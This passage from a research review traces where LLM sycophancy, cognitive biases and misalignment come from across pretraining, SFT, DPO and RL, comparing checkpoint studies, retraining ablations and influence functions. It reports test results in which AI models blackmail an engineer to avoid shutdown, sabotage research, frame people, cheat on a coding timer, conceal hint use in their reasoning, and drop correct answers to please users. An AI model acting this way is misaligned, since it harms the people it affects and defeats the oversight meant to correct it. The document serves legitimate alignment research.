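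Results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Because this reply names no option, they could not calculate a push, so they counted how often models abandoned a correct answer. They sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly each model had held its answer. Base models abandoned at most 20% of their answers in almost every fifth, and close to none of the firmest. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of the firmest. When the user's reply named a wrong option instead, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

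Yao and colleagues treat sycophancy as two behaviors with different origins. Models learn during pretraining to defer to claims in a prompt, and post-training teaches them to give way when a user objects. In Tülu 3, the tendency to give way was strongest after SFT and DPO reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every post-training stage.

### Testing a model that is not yet an assistant

The finding about objections is based on only three base models, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter once the conversation reached a second turn. Almost every comparison that starts from a base model has similar problems. A base model continues text, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question instead of an answer. A scoring rule designed for assistants can then count this failure to act like an assistant as a trait.

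Dhoot found a clear case in Olmo 3. The experiment hid an incorrect answer in the data attached to each exam question, then measured how often models followed this hint and how often their written reasoning concealed that they had. The base model had the highest concealment score of the four checkpoints. But 85% of its responses that counted as concealment ran to tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question, and never engaged with the hint. In most of the others, it wrote no reasoning or wrote it after the answer. Concealment fell to 43% after SFT, the largest change in the lineage, and much of that fall must come from the model learning to lay out an answer. The later rise to over 50% after DPO is not confounded in this way. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a paper on the same experiment, cautions that the trends may not extend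 beyond Olmo 3.

Researchers usually discard the responses they can't score. Yang and colleagues dropped base-model answers that went on to invent new questions, and on the personal advice benchmark they used another model to remove incoherent ones. The base model's score then comes from a different and probably easier set of questions than later checkpoints' scores.

The loss of usable prompts can be large. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's guess or a set of wrongly answered examples. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, and the researchers conclude that post-training largely produces the susceptibility. However, the base model yielded 3,707 usable pairs of prompts and the final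 model 11,046. For one cue, an irrelevant argument for a wrong answer, the base model yielded none. The paper's rule also ignores cases in which a cue moves the model to a third option, which could happen often in a model that is unsure what to do with the prompt.

This result on flips is the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found when a claim came before the question, even though four of the five model families are the same. Gupta and colleagues gave base and post-trained models identical prompts, and most of their cues were more elaborate than a one-sentence suggestion. Yao and colleagues tested every model both in plain text and in its chat template (the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins), and found that the template made little difference to base models. So the format alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, and nobody has yet compared the two sets of prompts directly.

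Assistant models may already have influenced a base model through its pretraining data. Qwen2.5 7B was the only base model that gave in readily in Gupta and colleagues' tests, with 5,580 flips against 3,677 for its post-trained version. Alibaba had used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the result, but comparing checkpoints can't test it.

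### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, avoided some of these problems by writing the model's first answer themselves. Each prompt contains a short first-person story, such as one about putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the assistant's verdict that the act was wrong or acceptable. Each story appears with both verdicts, so every checkpoint is tested on the same answers. The user then disagrees, challenges the answer or makes a neutral remark, and asks for the verdict again. The researchers measure the probabilities of the two verdict words, which they can do even with an early checkpoint.

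Huang and Cai measure how often a model abandons the planted verdict after the neutral remark, "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening", and subtract that rate from the rate under pressure. Without the subtraction, a model that can't keep track of its own position would appear to be flattering the user. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B abandoned the verdict with an average probability of 46% after the neutral remark alone.

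One study measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. In most lineages, the models were already yielding to opposing opinions before post-training began, but they started at different points. In Olmo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the flip rate by 24 points at the end of the first pretraining stage and by 59 points 2,000 steps into mid-training, when data with instructions and responses was introduced. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 points to 27. Between the base model and the release, the effect in the typical lineage changed by 11 points, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

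Two models with the same average can still give way on different questions. Huang and Cai call the pattern of yielding across questions an item map, and they asked which earlier checkpoint best predicts the map of a released model. The calculation has three steps. They first predict how much pressure affects the released model on each question, using only the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, and add up the squared errors on questions held out from the fitting. They then add the earlier checkpoint's own response to pressure as a predictor and compute the errors again. The result is the share of the error that the second step removes:

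I = 1 − (error with the pressure map) / (error without it).

Starting from unpressured answers matters because some questions are shaky for almost every model, and two maps could agree for that reason alone.

Pretraining predicted very little. To test whether the map depends on a model's post-training route, Huang and Cai compared siblings, which are models post-trained differently from the same base. Ai2's Tülu 3 8B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Hermes 3 all started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. For Tülu 3 8B, adding the map from its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the error left after predicting from unpressured answers, while adding a sibling's map removed 19%. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the flip probability from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model.

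Comparing siblings comes closer to measuring a but-for effect than following a single lineage does. Because the siblings share all of their pretraining, the differences between their maps must have arisen afterward. The comparison does not identify which part of post-training was responsible, since the companies used different data, methods and amounts of training. The 85% is also high partly because the DPO checkpoint comes late in training. Only RL separates it from the finished Tülu 3, and RL changed the map little. The SFT checkpoints are a harder test, and in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 lineages their maps removed between 39% and 89% of the error.

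It is also unclear how much of the map is due to the training recipe, because nobody trained these models twice on the same data with different random seeds. If two such runs produced maps that differed as much as those of sibling models, the pattern would be due more to chance than to Ai2's choice of data.

The base model's pattern survives in some cases. Ai2 also released versions of Olmo 3 7B that went straight from the base model to RL, and for those, predicting from the base model removed between 33% and 94% of the error. This suggests that SFT and DPO overwrite a pattern that RL alone would have partly kept. An auditor looking for the questions on which a model is most likely to give in should therefore start from the model's own earlier checkpoints. For Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the questions most sensitive for the DPO checkpoint were also among the most sensitive for the final model, compared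 with half of those identified from a sibling model.

### Why the studies disagree

The four main studies all measure whether a model gives way to a user, but their methods differ in almost every detail. The row for Yang and colleagues describes their factual benchmark, which is the closest to the other three studies' tests.

| Study | First answer | Pressure from the user | Scoring | Where yielding arises |
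|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The model's own | Four rebuttals of increasing strength | Another model judges the text | Mostly by the end of SFT |
| Blank and colleagues | The model's own | One objection, in 11 wordings | Share of correct answers dropped | Grows most in DPO (Olmo 3 7B) |
| Yao and colleagues | The model's own | A claim before the question, or a reply after the answer | Probabilities of answer letters | Pretraining for claims, post-training for objections |
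| Huang and Cai | Planted | An opinion or a challenge, compared with a neutral remark | Probabilities of two verdict words | Usually before post-training |

The findings conflict most on base models. Yao and colleagues' base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected. Huang and Cai found that most lineages already gave in before post-training, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, base models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers.

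Planting the first answer probably explains part of this. Yao and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly by itself. Each story appears with both verdicts, so a planted verdict often differs from the one the model would have given, and a model should be more likely to abandon such a verdict. The choice of models also matters, since Huang and Cai saw yielding jump in Olmo 3 when instruction data entered mid-training, and Yao and colleagues did not test that model.

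The high rates in Yang and colleagues' base models may instead come from the design of their test. Their rebuttals included justifications and citations, which give a model more reason to change its answer than a bare "I don't think that's right" does. They also judged free-form text and had no neutral turn for comparison, so a base model that answered a math problem correctly and then gave a wrong answer would count as sycophantic even if the user's objection didn't cause the change.

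Both teams found that DPO raised the rate at which Olmo 3 7B gave up correct answers, by 20 points in Blank and colleagues' study and 3.3 in the other. Blank and colleagues used only questions that every model in their study answered correctly, which models probably answer firmly, and the user objected only once. The SFT checkpoint rarely gave way there, which left plenty of room for a rise. In the other study, the same checkpoint had already given up 60.5% of its answers after four rebuttals of increasing strength.

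The studies' results agree more than their headlines do when the model lineage and the behavior are the same. All three teams that objected to Tülu 3 8B's correct answers found that DPO made it slightly or clearly less likely to abandon them. In all three studies, DPO made Olmo models more likely to abandon correct answers, although Yao and colleagues used the earlier OLMo 2. Preference optimization can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the recipe, so this evidence doesn't support a general claim that it does or doesn't make language models sycophantic.

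### Checks for a checkpoint comparison

Before attributing a trait to a stage, a researcher should confirm that each checkpoint was trained from the one before it and that no stage between them is missing. Olmo 3 7B Instruct fails the first check because its SFT started from a related model's checkpoint. SmolLM3 is an example of how a missing stage can lead a researcher to credit the wrong one.

Scores from the end of each stage can also miss a rise and fall during the stage. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) counts how many of 76 tasks led Olmo 3 to pursue aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The count was 19 after SFT, 29 after DPO, 35 after 200 steps of RL and 9 at the end of RL. Comparing only the endpoints would show that RL reduced the behavior, but not that stopping RL at step 200 would have left the model pursuing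 these aims on more tasks than before RL.

Researchers should compare checkpoints on the same questions, including after filtering. De Marez and colleagues did this by comparing two models only on questions where both preferred the right answer before any pressure. Researchers should also report the number of discarded responses next to each score, because a base model that loses two-thirds of its data is hardly comparable with a later checkpoint that loses almost none. Huang and Cai used questions with known answers to screen checkpoints, and marked those that failed. Early Olmo 3 checkpoints failed this screen in the chat template, so the jump during mid-training is visible only in the plain-text version of the test.

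Comparisons between checkpoints also need to account for prompt format. Yao and colleagues found that Mistral's released model typically favored its answers by 5 to 8 units of log-odds in plain text, and by 14 to 16 in its chat template. A researcher who tested the base model in plain text and the released model in a template would mistake all of that difference for an effect of post-training on the parameters. For reasoning models, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes a similar control, testing Olmo 3's Think checkpoints both normally and with an empty block in place of the reasoning. This separates the effect of writing out the reasoning from that of the learned parameters.

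Researchers need to check the scoring rule against what models write. After reading the probabilities of the answer letters, Yao and colleagues let their models keep writing. The letter each model wrote matched the most probable one at least 98.5% of the time, except in two base models that sometimes gave no letter. For sycophancy, a neutral turn shows how often a model changes its answer even when the user doesn't push back. Comparing checkpoints on answers they held with equal confidence avoids mistaking greater confidence for resistance to the user.

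None of these checks accounts for variation between training runs. Huang and Cai's error bars, for example, cover variation from the choice of questions but not from rerunning the same stage. A published lineage contains only one run of each stage, so measuring this variation requires repeating the stage.

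## Retraining with one stage changed or left out

To measure a stage's but-for effect directly, a researcher trains the model a second time with only that stage changed and compares the two finished models. The researcher can skip the stage, change its data, or swap its data with another model's. Both versions go through the same later stages, so the comparison includes whatever those stages do to strengthen or erase the trait.

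The compute required depends mostly on how early the change comes, since the researcher has to repeat every stage after it. The base models that Tice and colleagues compared took a lot of compute to train, even though each trained on less than a tenth as much text as Olmo 3. Shortcuts that save compute can bias the result. A small stand-in model may be unable to show the trait. Tice and colleagues' models could not carry out long tasks with tools, which is one reason their test consists of two-option questions. LoRA, a common shortcut in fine-tuning, freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This limits how much a new stage can change the model, which may make the earlier stages look more important than they are.

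Two runs of the same recipe also differ by chance, because the random seed sets the order of the data and the starting values of any new parameters. If the trait score varies between such runs with standard deviation σ, and the researcher trains n models per condition, the standard error of the difference is

SE = σ √(2/n).

With σ at 5 points and one model per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 13-point difference could easily be chance. Training three models per condition reduces the standard error to about 4 points. Error bars that cover only the choice of questions or wordings don't include this variation between training runs.

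### Gemini without its later stages

A developer with access to its own pretrained models can leave out the late stages with relatively little compute. Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team did this in a 2026 post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The team trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only SFT on the Gemini data mixture, then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as RL.

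The comparison covered four kinds of test. The first put the model in a dilemma and measured how often it made the wrong decision and how often it seemed aware of being tested. The second counted unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. The third was a coding environment where the model had to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script the model could not edit, and another model judged whether it cheated. The fourth ran both versions on 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's developer tool, and used models to check the responses for a list of behaviors.

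The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout, including on cheating, which people often blame on RL. The team had not expected this. It concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. It cautioned against extending this claim to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

Leaving out every stage after SFT made little difference on these tests. The result does not show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed, which a reader of Google DeepMind's post asked about. Another reader suggested that Gemini's safety RL may be weak, in which case skipping it would change little even if RL can have large effects elsewhere. The same reader thought the dilemmas might not measure the properties RL affects. A third asked whether the SFT data and settings matched those used for the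 production models. If they did not, the comparison would mix the effect of changing SFT with the effect of removing the later stages.

A model retrained without RL could still pick up habits that earlier models acquired in RL, if those models wrote some of its SFT responses.

### Dropping data or replacing it

If SFT matters this much, a developer might try to remove a bad trait by deleting the SFT examples that teach it. The same team tried this and found that deleting examples and replacing them can lead to opposite conclusions about their effect.

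In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), the team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. One version learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to those prompts, and another from the responses that Ai2 had originally used. On a modified version of a blackmail test, the model trained on Gemini's responses blackmailed and the other did not. Both had the same pretraining and the same prompts, so the difference came from the responses. (The team checked whether the second model had merely become too weak to notice the opportunity. It noticed slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.)

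The team then looked at the 540 prompts on which either source's response involved playing a role. The blackmail disappeared when they used Ai2's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the other 9,460, and it appeared when they swapped the two sources. But when they dropped the 540 prompts and kept Gemini's responses for the rest, the blackmail hardly changed.

So the but-for effect of the role-playing responses is close to zero if they are simply removed, and close to the whole trait if they are replaced with Ai2's responses to the same prompts. This is probably because the remaining Gemini responses contain milder or related versions of the behavior, which are enough to teach it unless other examples counter it, as Ai2's do.

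Replacing the responses also controls for the prompts and the size of the dataset, whereas deleting most of a dataset may leave so little that the model overfits to it. But the new responses have traits of their own, so a swap measures the difference between two sources. If the new responses discourage blackmail, the measured effect includes that discouragement.

Different traits also came from different parts of the SFT data. The team measured how much negative emotion the model expressed when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong. That score fell when the SFT prompts changed, but it depended little on which model had written the responses.

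### Swapping instruction data between base models

A researcher can compare pretraining with SFT by varying both at once. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for cognitive biases, such as the tendency to give a higher number after seeing a high number in the question. They trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 (originally used for OLMo) and Flan (originally used for T5). They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced 12 models.

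The test covers 32 biases. For most, it compares answers to a neutral prompt with answers to the same prompt plus something that would sway a biased person. To test for anchoring, for example, the second prompt asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% for some purpose before asking how much it would allocate. Each bias gets a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect. Each model's 32 scores form a profile, and the researchers tested whether profiles were more alike among models with the same base or those with the same instruction data.

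The bias profiles were more alike among models with the same base. The average distance between profiles was 1.18 for models that shared a base and 1.33 for models that did not, a difference of 11%. It was 1.24 for models that shared instruction data and 1.28 for models that did not, a difference of 4%. Random groupings gave a difference of about 1%. The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. On this measure, pretraining matters about three times as much as the instruction data, but models with the same base were still nearly as far apart as models with different ones. Neither factor alone therefore explains a large part of the variation, and the random seed is one possible source of it.

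The seeds did affect the results, with some biases near zero in one run and much stronger in another run of the same recipe. Researchers who trained only one model per combination could have reported the wrong direction for some biases. Even when averaged over three runs, the scores correlated only moderately with those of the original released models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Chance is not the only possible reason, because Itzhak and colleagues had used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

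One of their results shows that swapping datasets can reverse the conclusion drawn from comparing checkpoints. It concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After SFT on its original data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After SFT on each other's data, most of the OLMo versions still scored negative and most of the T5 versions positive. The bias first appeared during SFT, but its direction depended on which base model SFT started from. A researcher who only compared checkpoints would have concluded that SFT instilled both biases.

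It is less clear that pretraining data causes the difference between the two base models. T5 also has more parameters than OLMo and a different architecture, either of which could produce the effect. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which resemble each other more closely, and again found that profiles grouped by base model. Other people had made those versions with full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, so LoRA can't fully explain the grouping. But this comparison was less controlled because the fine-tuning recipes differed.

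The result also depends on the range of instruction data tested. Tulu-2, Flan and ShareGPT (the other dataset in the repeat) are all general collections that weren't designed to teach or remove a bias. A dataset designed to do so could well have moved the profiles further than changing the base model did.

### Changing the pretraining text

Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on several corpora but rejected it as costly and unrealistic. Tice and colleagues did it at small scale. Their four models share an architecture and differ only in what the pretraining and mid-training text contains about AI, so comparing them isolates the effect of that text, which comparing OLMo and T5 cannot do. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behavior, the model pretrained with added examples of well-behaved AIs was still 25 points less misaligned than the ordinary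 one.

A gap that large is probably not due to chance, even with one model per condition. The 6-point rise in the base model pretrained with added documents about misbehaving AIs is much less certain. On questions with no matching documents, that model scored the same as the ordinary one. The experiment gives good evidence that examples of good behavior help, but weaker evidence that extra examples of bad behavior hurt.

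How much of the effect survives post-training depends on what the post-training contains. Tice and colleagues used Ai2's SFT and DPO recipes for Olmo 3, in which the safety examples mostly concern harmful requests from users. Their test covers deception, avoiding shutdown and seeking power, so the post-training contained little that could overwrite what the models had learned about those situations in pretraining. It also included no RL. The researchers acknowledge that this mismatch makes it hard to compare pretraining with post-training as ways to improve alignment. They also trained the finished models further on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and misalignment rates stayed roughly the same.

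Later training can remove the effect of smaller additions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals. The resulting model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40% for a version trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, so the measured effect depends on whether the models are tested before or after that step. The comparison was also unequal, because the documents contained about 27 times as many training tokens as the answers did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh therefore describe it as a comparison of whole training procedures rather than of formats.

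Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples late in training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. When they left pretraining unchanged and added the examples in a final 1 billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic and half repeated from mid-training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had good examples throughout. A developer can therefore test an addition to pretraining for a fraction of a percent of the cost of a new run. Testing a deletion has no similar shortcut, because there is no inexpensive way to return a model that has already trained on a text to the state it would have been in without that text.

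Two further experiments are evidence against the hypothesis that any positive depiction of AI helps. The researchers rewrote public-domain fiction to include kind AIs, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn, and added it in mid-training. The fiction helped far less than documents about the kinds of high-stakes choices that appear in the test. They suggest that this is because most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, or because a model of this size can't generalize from everyday kindness to a decision about shutdown. The high-stakes documents may have worked better mainly because they resemble the test questions.

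The other experiment was on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples behaves badly in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. All four became misaligned on every dataset, and none of the pretraining mixes consistently did better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship". Pretraining on good examples had changed the model's default behavior but gave no measurable protection against later fine-tuning on harmful advice.

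### Anthropic's explanation of Claude's blackmail

The most ambitious attempt to trace a trait in a commercial model by retraining concerns blackmail in Claude 4. In the test, Claude works as an agent with access to a company's email and learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

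Kutasov and colleagues began with three hypotheses about why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a test. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have encouraged the behavior by mistake. Training for other purposes, such as coding ability, might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI. They now think the gap is largely responsible, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while in the blackmail test the model acts on its own with tools. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

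Part of the evidence comes from a related test in which the model can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt called the AI something other than Claude, though the rate was still fairly high under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training shaped the Claude character, and that the model behaves worse as it moves away from that character.

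Kutasov and colleagues also changed what the base model had learned about AI by continuing its training on synthetic documents. Some discussed Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), and others told stories about AIs that behave well. They then applied SFT on ordinary chat transcripts. None of the documents were about blackmail, yet a large set of them lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Unlike Tice and colleagues, they found fiction useful. Their models were larger and their stories described the characters' reasoning, but they say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

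Another set of experiments changed the SFT data of Claude Sonnet 4. The scores here average over blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, so they are not comparable with the 65%. The researchers wrote thousands of scenarios similar to the test, sampled Claude's responses and kept the roughly 10,000 in which it behaved well. Training on these lowered misalignment only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses with an added instruction to weigh the ethics of the situation, and removed the instruction before training. This lowered misalignment to about 3%. The model takes the acceptable action in both datasets, but the reasoning it gives is different.

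In another dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice, and Claude answers thoughtfully. Three million tokens of this data produced as much improvement as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. When the researchers left out the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, misalignment was 19%.

Finally, they checked whether such gains last through RL. They prepared four versions of a smaller model, one with only generic SFT and three also trained on the constitutional documents, and ran RL on environments aimed at harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned at the start remained so throughout. The generic version improved slightly and soon leveled off. In a separate RL experiment, adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat environments made misalignment fall faster, even though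 the model never needed the tools.

### From a remedy to an origin

Most of these experiments show that a change in training reduces blackmail, which isn't evidence of where the behavior came from. Better safety training could suppress blackmail whether the model learned it from science fiction, stories about people, or RL on coding tasks.

The gap hypothesis claims that one stage produced the behavior and that another failed to stop it. These are separate claims, because a stage can fail to suppress a trait without having produced it. Both stages can still have a large but-for effect, since changing either one might prevent the blackmail. The table compares the main findings with the three hypotheses.

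| Finding | Safety training encouraged it | Other training generalized badly | Pretraining supplied it and safety training missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More misbehavior under names other than Claude | Unexpected | Compatible | Expected |
| Documents about good AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19% | Compatible | Compatible | Expected |
| Better-reasoned responses cut misalignment from 22% to about 3% | Compatible | Compatible | Expected |
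| Harmlessness RL lowered misalignment slightly | Unexpected | Compatible | Expected |

The evidence counts against the idea that safety training encouraged blackmail. If it had, the behavior would probably be strongest in the Claude character and get worse with more of the same training. The opposite happened in both cases, at least in the smaller model used for the RL run.

This result is much weaker evidence against the idea that other training generalized badly. Kutasov and colleagues argue that misalignment fell during RL even in the generic version, so neither safety training nor the rest of post-training was the source. But they chose the RL environments for being the most likely to reduce misalignment. The run left out the coding and agent tasks that are the suspected source under this hypothesis, so it could not have shown whether they raise the blackmail rate. The effect of the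 name doesn't settle the question either, because a drive learned on tasks that never mention Claude could also be strongest when the prompt uses another name.

Training on tool-use tasks can have this kind of side effect. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes SFT of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on synthetic records of an agent using tools. In tests from the same suite as the blackmail scenario, the model's rate of leaking information rose from 4.6% to about 24%, and filtering the harmful actions out of the records made no real difference. The experiment shows that post-training can produce misbehavior in such tests, but blackmail stayed below 3%, so it doesn't come close to explaining Claude's blackmail rates.

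The starting models in the document experiments are better evidence against RL as the source. They had gone from pretraining to SFT with no RL of their own, and without the added documents their blackmail rate was 65%. RL on the model itself is therefore not needed for a high rate. This is the same kind of stage-skip result as Google DeepMind's, and in some ways it is more informative about the origin than the drop to 19%. However, the SFT transcripts came from Anthropic's production RL data. If a model that had been through RL wrote those responses, they might have passed the behavior on. In Gemini 3 Flash, changing who wrote the responses was enough to determine whether the model blackmailed.

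That finding also suggests that pretraining alone doesn't explain the blackmail. Gemini 3 Flash had the same pretraining whether it learned from Gemini's responses or Ai2's, but only one of the two versions blackmailed. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles, and that SFT passes this tendency on. Pretraining may still have provided the story that the model acts out. Claude could differ from Gemini, but the same swap on Claude's base model would show whether its pretraining leads to blackmail under any ordinary SFT or only under Anthropic's.

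Even if pretraining is the source, the experiments don't identify which text is responsible. When Anthropic publicized the research, it attributed the blackmail more specifically to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Simon Lermen objected in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026), where "hyperstition" means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. In the discussion below the post, Lermen offered two other explanations that fit the data. The model could have drawn on stories of people blackmailing people and taken the role of the disgruntled employee, in a scenario whose planted clues all point toward blackmail. Or RL could have given it a weak drive for power. In both cases, training on many positive stories would have overwhelmed the tendency.

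A commenter replied that Lermen was confusing why Claude blackmails with how to fix it, since stories about AI could be the cause even if more post-training is the better fix. The commenter found that cause plausible because positive stories change behavior after standard post-training, which shows that the model's expectations from pretraining still matter. But they agreed that the research does not single out stories about evil AI as the cause, and guessed that role-playing and the contrived scenario were also important.

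The reply is correct that the result is some evidence for pretraining, but a large effect from adding text is a poor measure of the effect of the existing text. In Tice and colleagues' base models, adding good examples had more than twice the effect of removing nearly all discussion of AI. The effect of removal is the one relevant to Anthropic's claim, and it was measured in a small model answering multiple-choice questions. It also doesn't separate the effect of text about villainous AIs from that of everything else the filter removed, such as news and technical articles about AI.

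Two retraining experiments would answer most of the remaining questions. To test whether other training contributed, Anthropic could start from Claude 4's base model, give it SFT on responses that no RL-trained model had written, and then run the original coding and agent RL without any safety environments. If the blackmail rate was already high before RL and stayed level, RL would be an unlikely source. If the rate started low and rose during RL, pretraining alone would not explain where the behavior came from. The gap in safety training would still explain why nothing stopped it.

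Testing the claim about evil AI would take four new pretraining runs, plus any repeats to allow for chance, on models large enough to work through a mailbox and see the opportunity for blackmail. One run would replace stories of hostile AIs with other fiction, another would replace stories of people blackmailing people, a third would replace both in case either kind alone is enough to produce blackmail, and a fourth would leave the text unchanged. All four models would then go through Claude 4's original post-training, including the gap in its safety data, because repairing the gap could lower every blackmail rate to near zero and hide any difference between the runs. Kutasov and colleagues report no experiment of this kind.

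## Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Retraining measures a but-for effect directly, but for an early stage it can cost nearly as much as building the model did. Gradient methods estimate the effect from the existing model, sometimes using its saved checkpoints. The researcher calculates how far a change in the training data would have moved the final parameters, and then how much that would have changed the trait score.

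### Influence functions and their assumptions

The oldest of these methods is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. Suppose training minimizes the average loss over N examples and reaches the minimum, θ*. Removing one example z shifts that minimum slightly. The influence function estimates the resulting change in a trait score f as

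Δf ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The last term, ∇L(z, θ*), is the gradient of the loss on z. It measures how quickly that loss changes as each parameter changes, and therefore how strongly training on z pushes each parameter. H, the Hessian, contains the curvature of the average loss, or how quickly its gradient changes. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the gradient on z into how far the parameters move. They move less in directions where the average loss curves sharply, because moving in those directions would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Finally, ∇f converts the movement into a change in the trait score.

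In a simple case, a model has one parameter, and training sets it to the mean of 100 numbers by minimizing half the average squared distance to them, so the curvature is 1. If the mean is 5, the formula predicts that removing the number 15 will lower it by 0.1, and the actual drop is 0.101.

In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that the formula assumes training has reached a unique minimum, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Training in stages adds another problem because each stage has its own objective. If a researcher pools the pretraining and SFT data, the formula treats the final parameters as the best fit to the combined data, although SFT may have undone part of the fit to the pretraining text.

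Applying the formula to the last stage alone is no better, because that leaves out pretraining. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) explains why. If the fine-tuning loss were strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), training would end at that point from any start, so changing the pretraining data could not affect the result.

### Linking two stages with a penalty

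Chen and colleagues dealt with this by treating fine-tuning as if it included a small penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, use the same device for language models. Fine-tuning then minimizes

F(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pre‖²,

where F is the fine-tuning loss, θ_pre the pretrained parameters and α the strength of the penalty. A change in the pretraining data moves θ_pre, and the penalty passes part of that movement on to the final model. With one parameter and a fine-tuning loss of curvature h, the part passed on is α/(h + α).

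Chen and colleagues tested their version on small image classifiers by removing one pretraining image at a time and rerunning both training stages. When fine-tuning left the pretrained layers fixed, the predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.62 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.47 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When fine-tuning updated those layers too, as SFT usually does, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.40. Ignoring curvature lowered the MNIST correlation from 0.47 to 0.17. Tripling the number of fine-tuning examples and steps reduced the estimated influence of pretraining by about a third.

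Bao and colleagues applied the approach to dolly-v2-3b, a chat model with about 3 billion parameters. To avoid computing a gradient for every pretraining document, they first selected documents similar in meaning to the question they wanted to explain. This selection makes sense for tracing facts, and their method beat the single-stage formula on a fact-tracing test. The selection is riskier for traits, because the text from which a model learned to make threats may not resemble the prompt that elicits one.

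A more basic weakness is that developers don't normally train with the penalty, so the analyst has to choose α. The estimated share of pretraining's effect that survives fine-tuning then depends on that choice, when it should depend on the length and learning rate of fine-tuning.

### Following a displacement through later training

Unrolling avoids the problem by following the training updates themselves. Imagine two runs of a model with one parameter. They are identical except that one of them skipped an early stage, so they enter the next stage a distance δ apart. Each step of training subtracts the learning rate η times the slope of the loss. If the loss has curvature h, the slopes at the two points differ by hδ, and after one step the distance is

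δ − ηhδ = (1 − ηh)δ.

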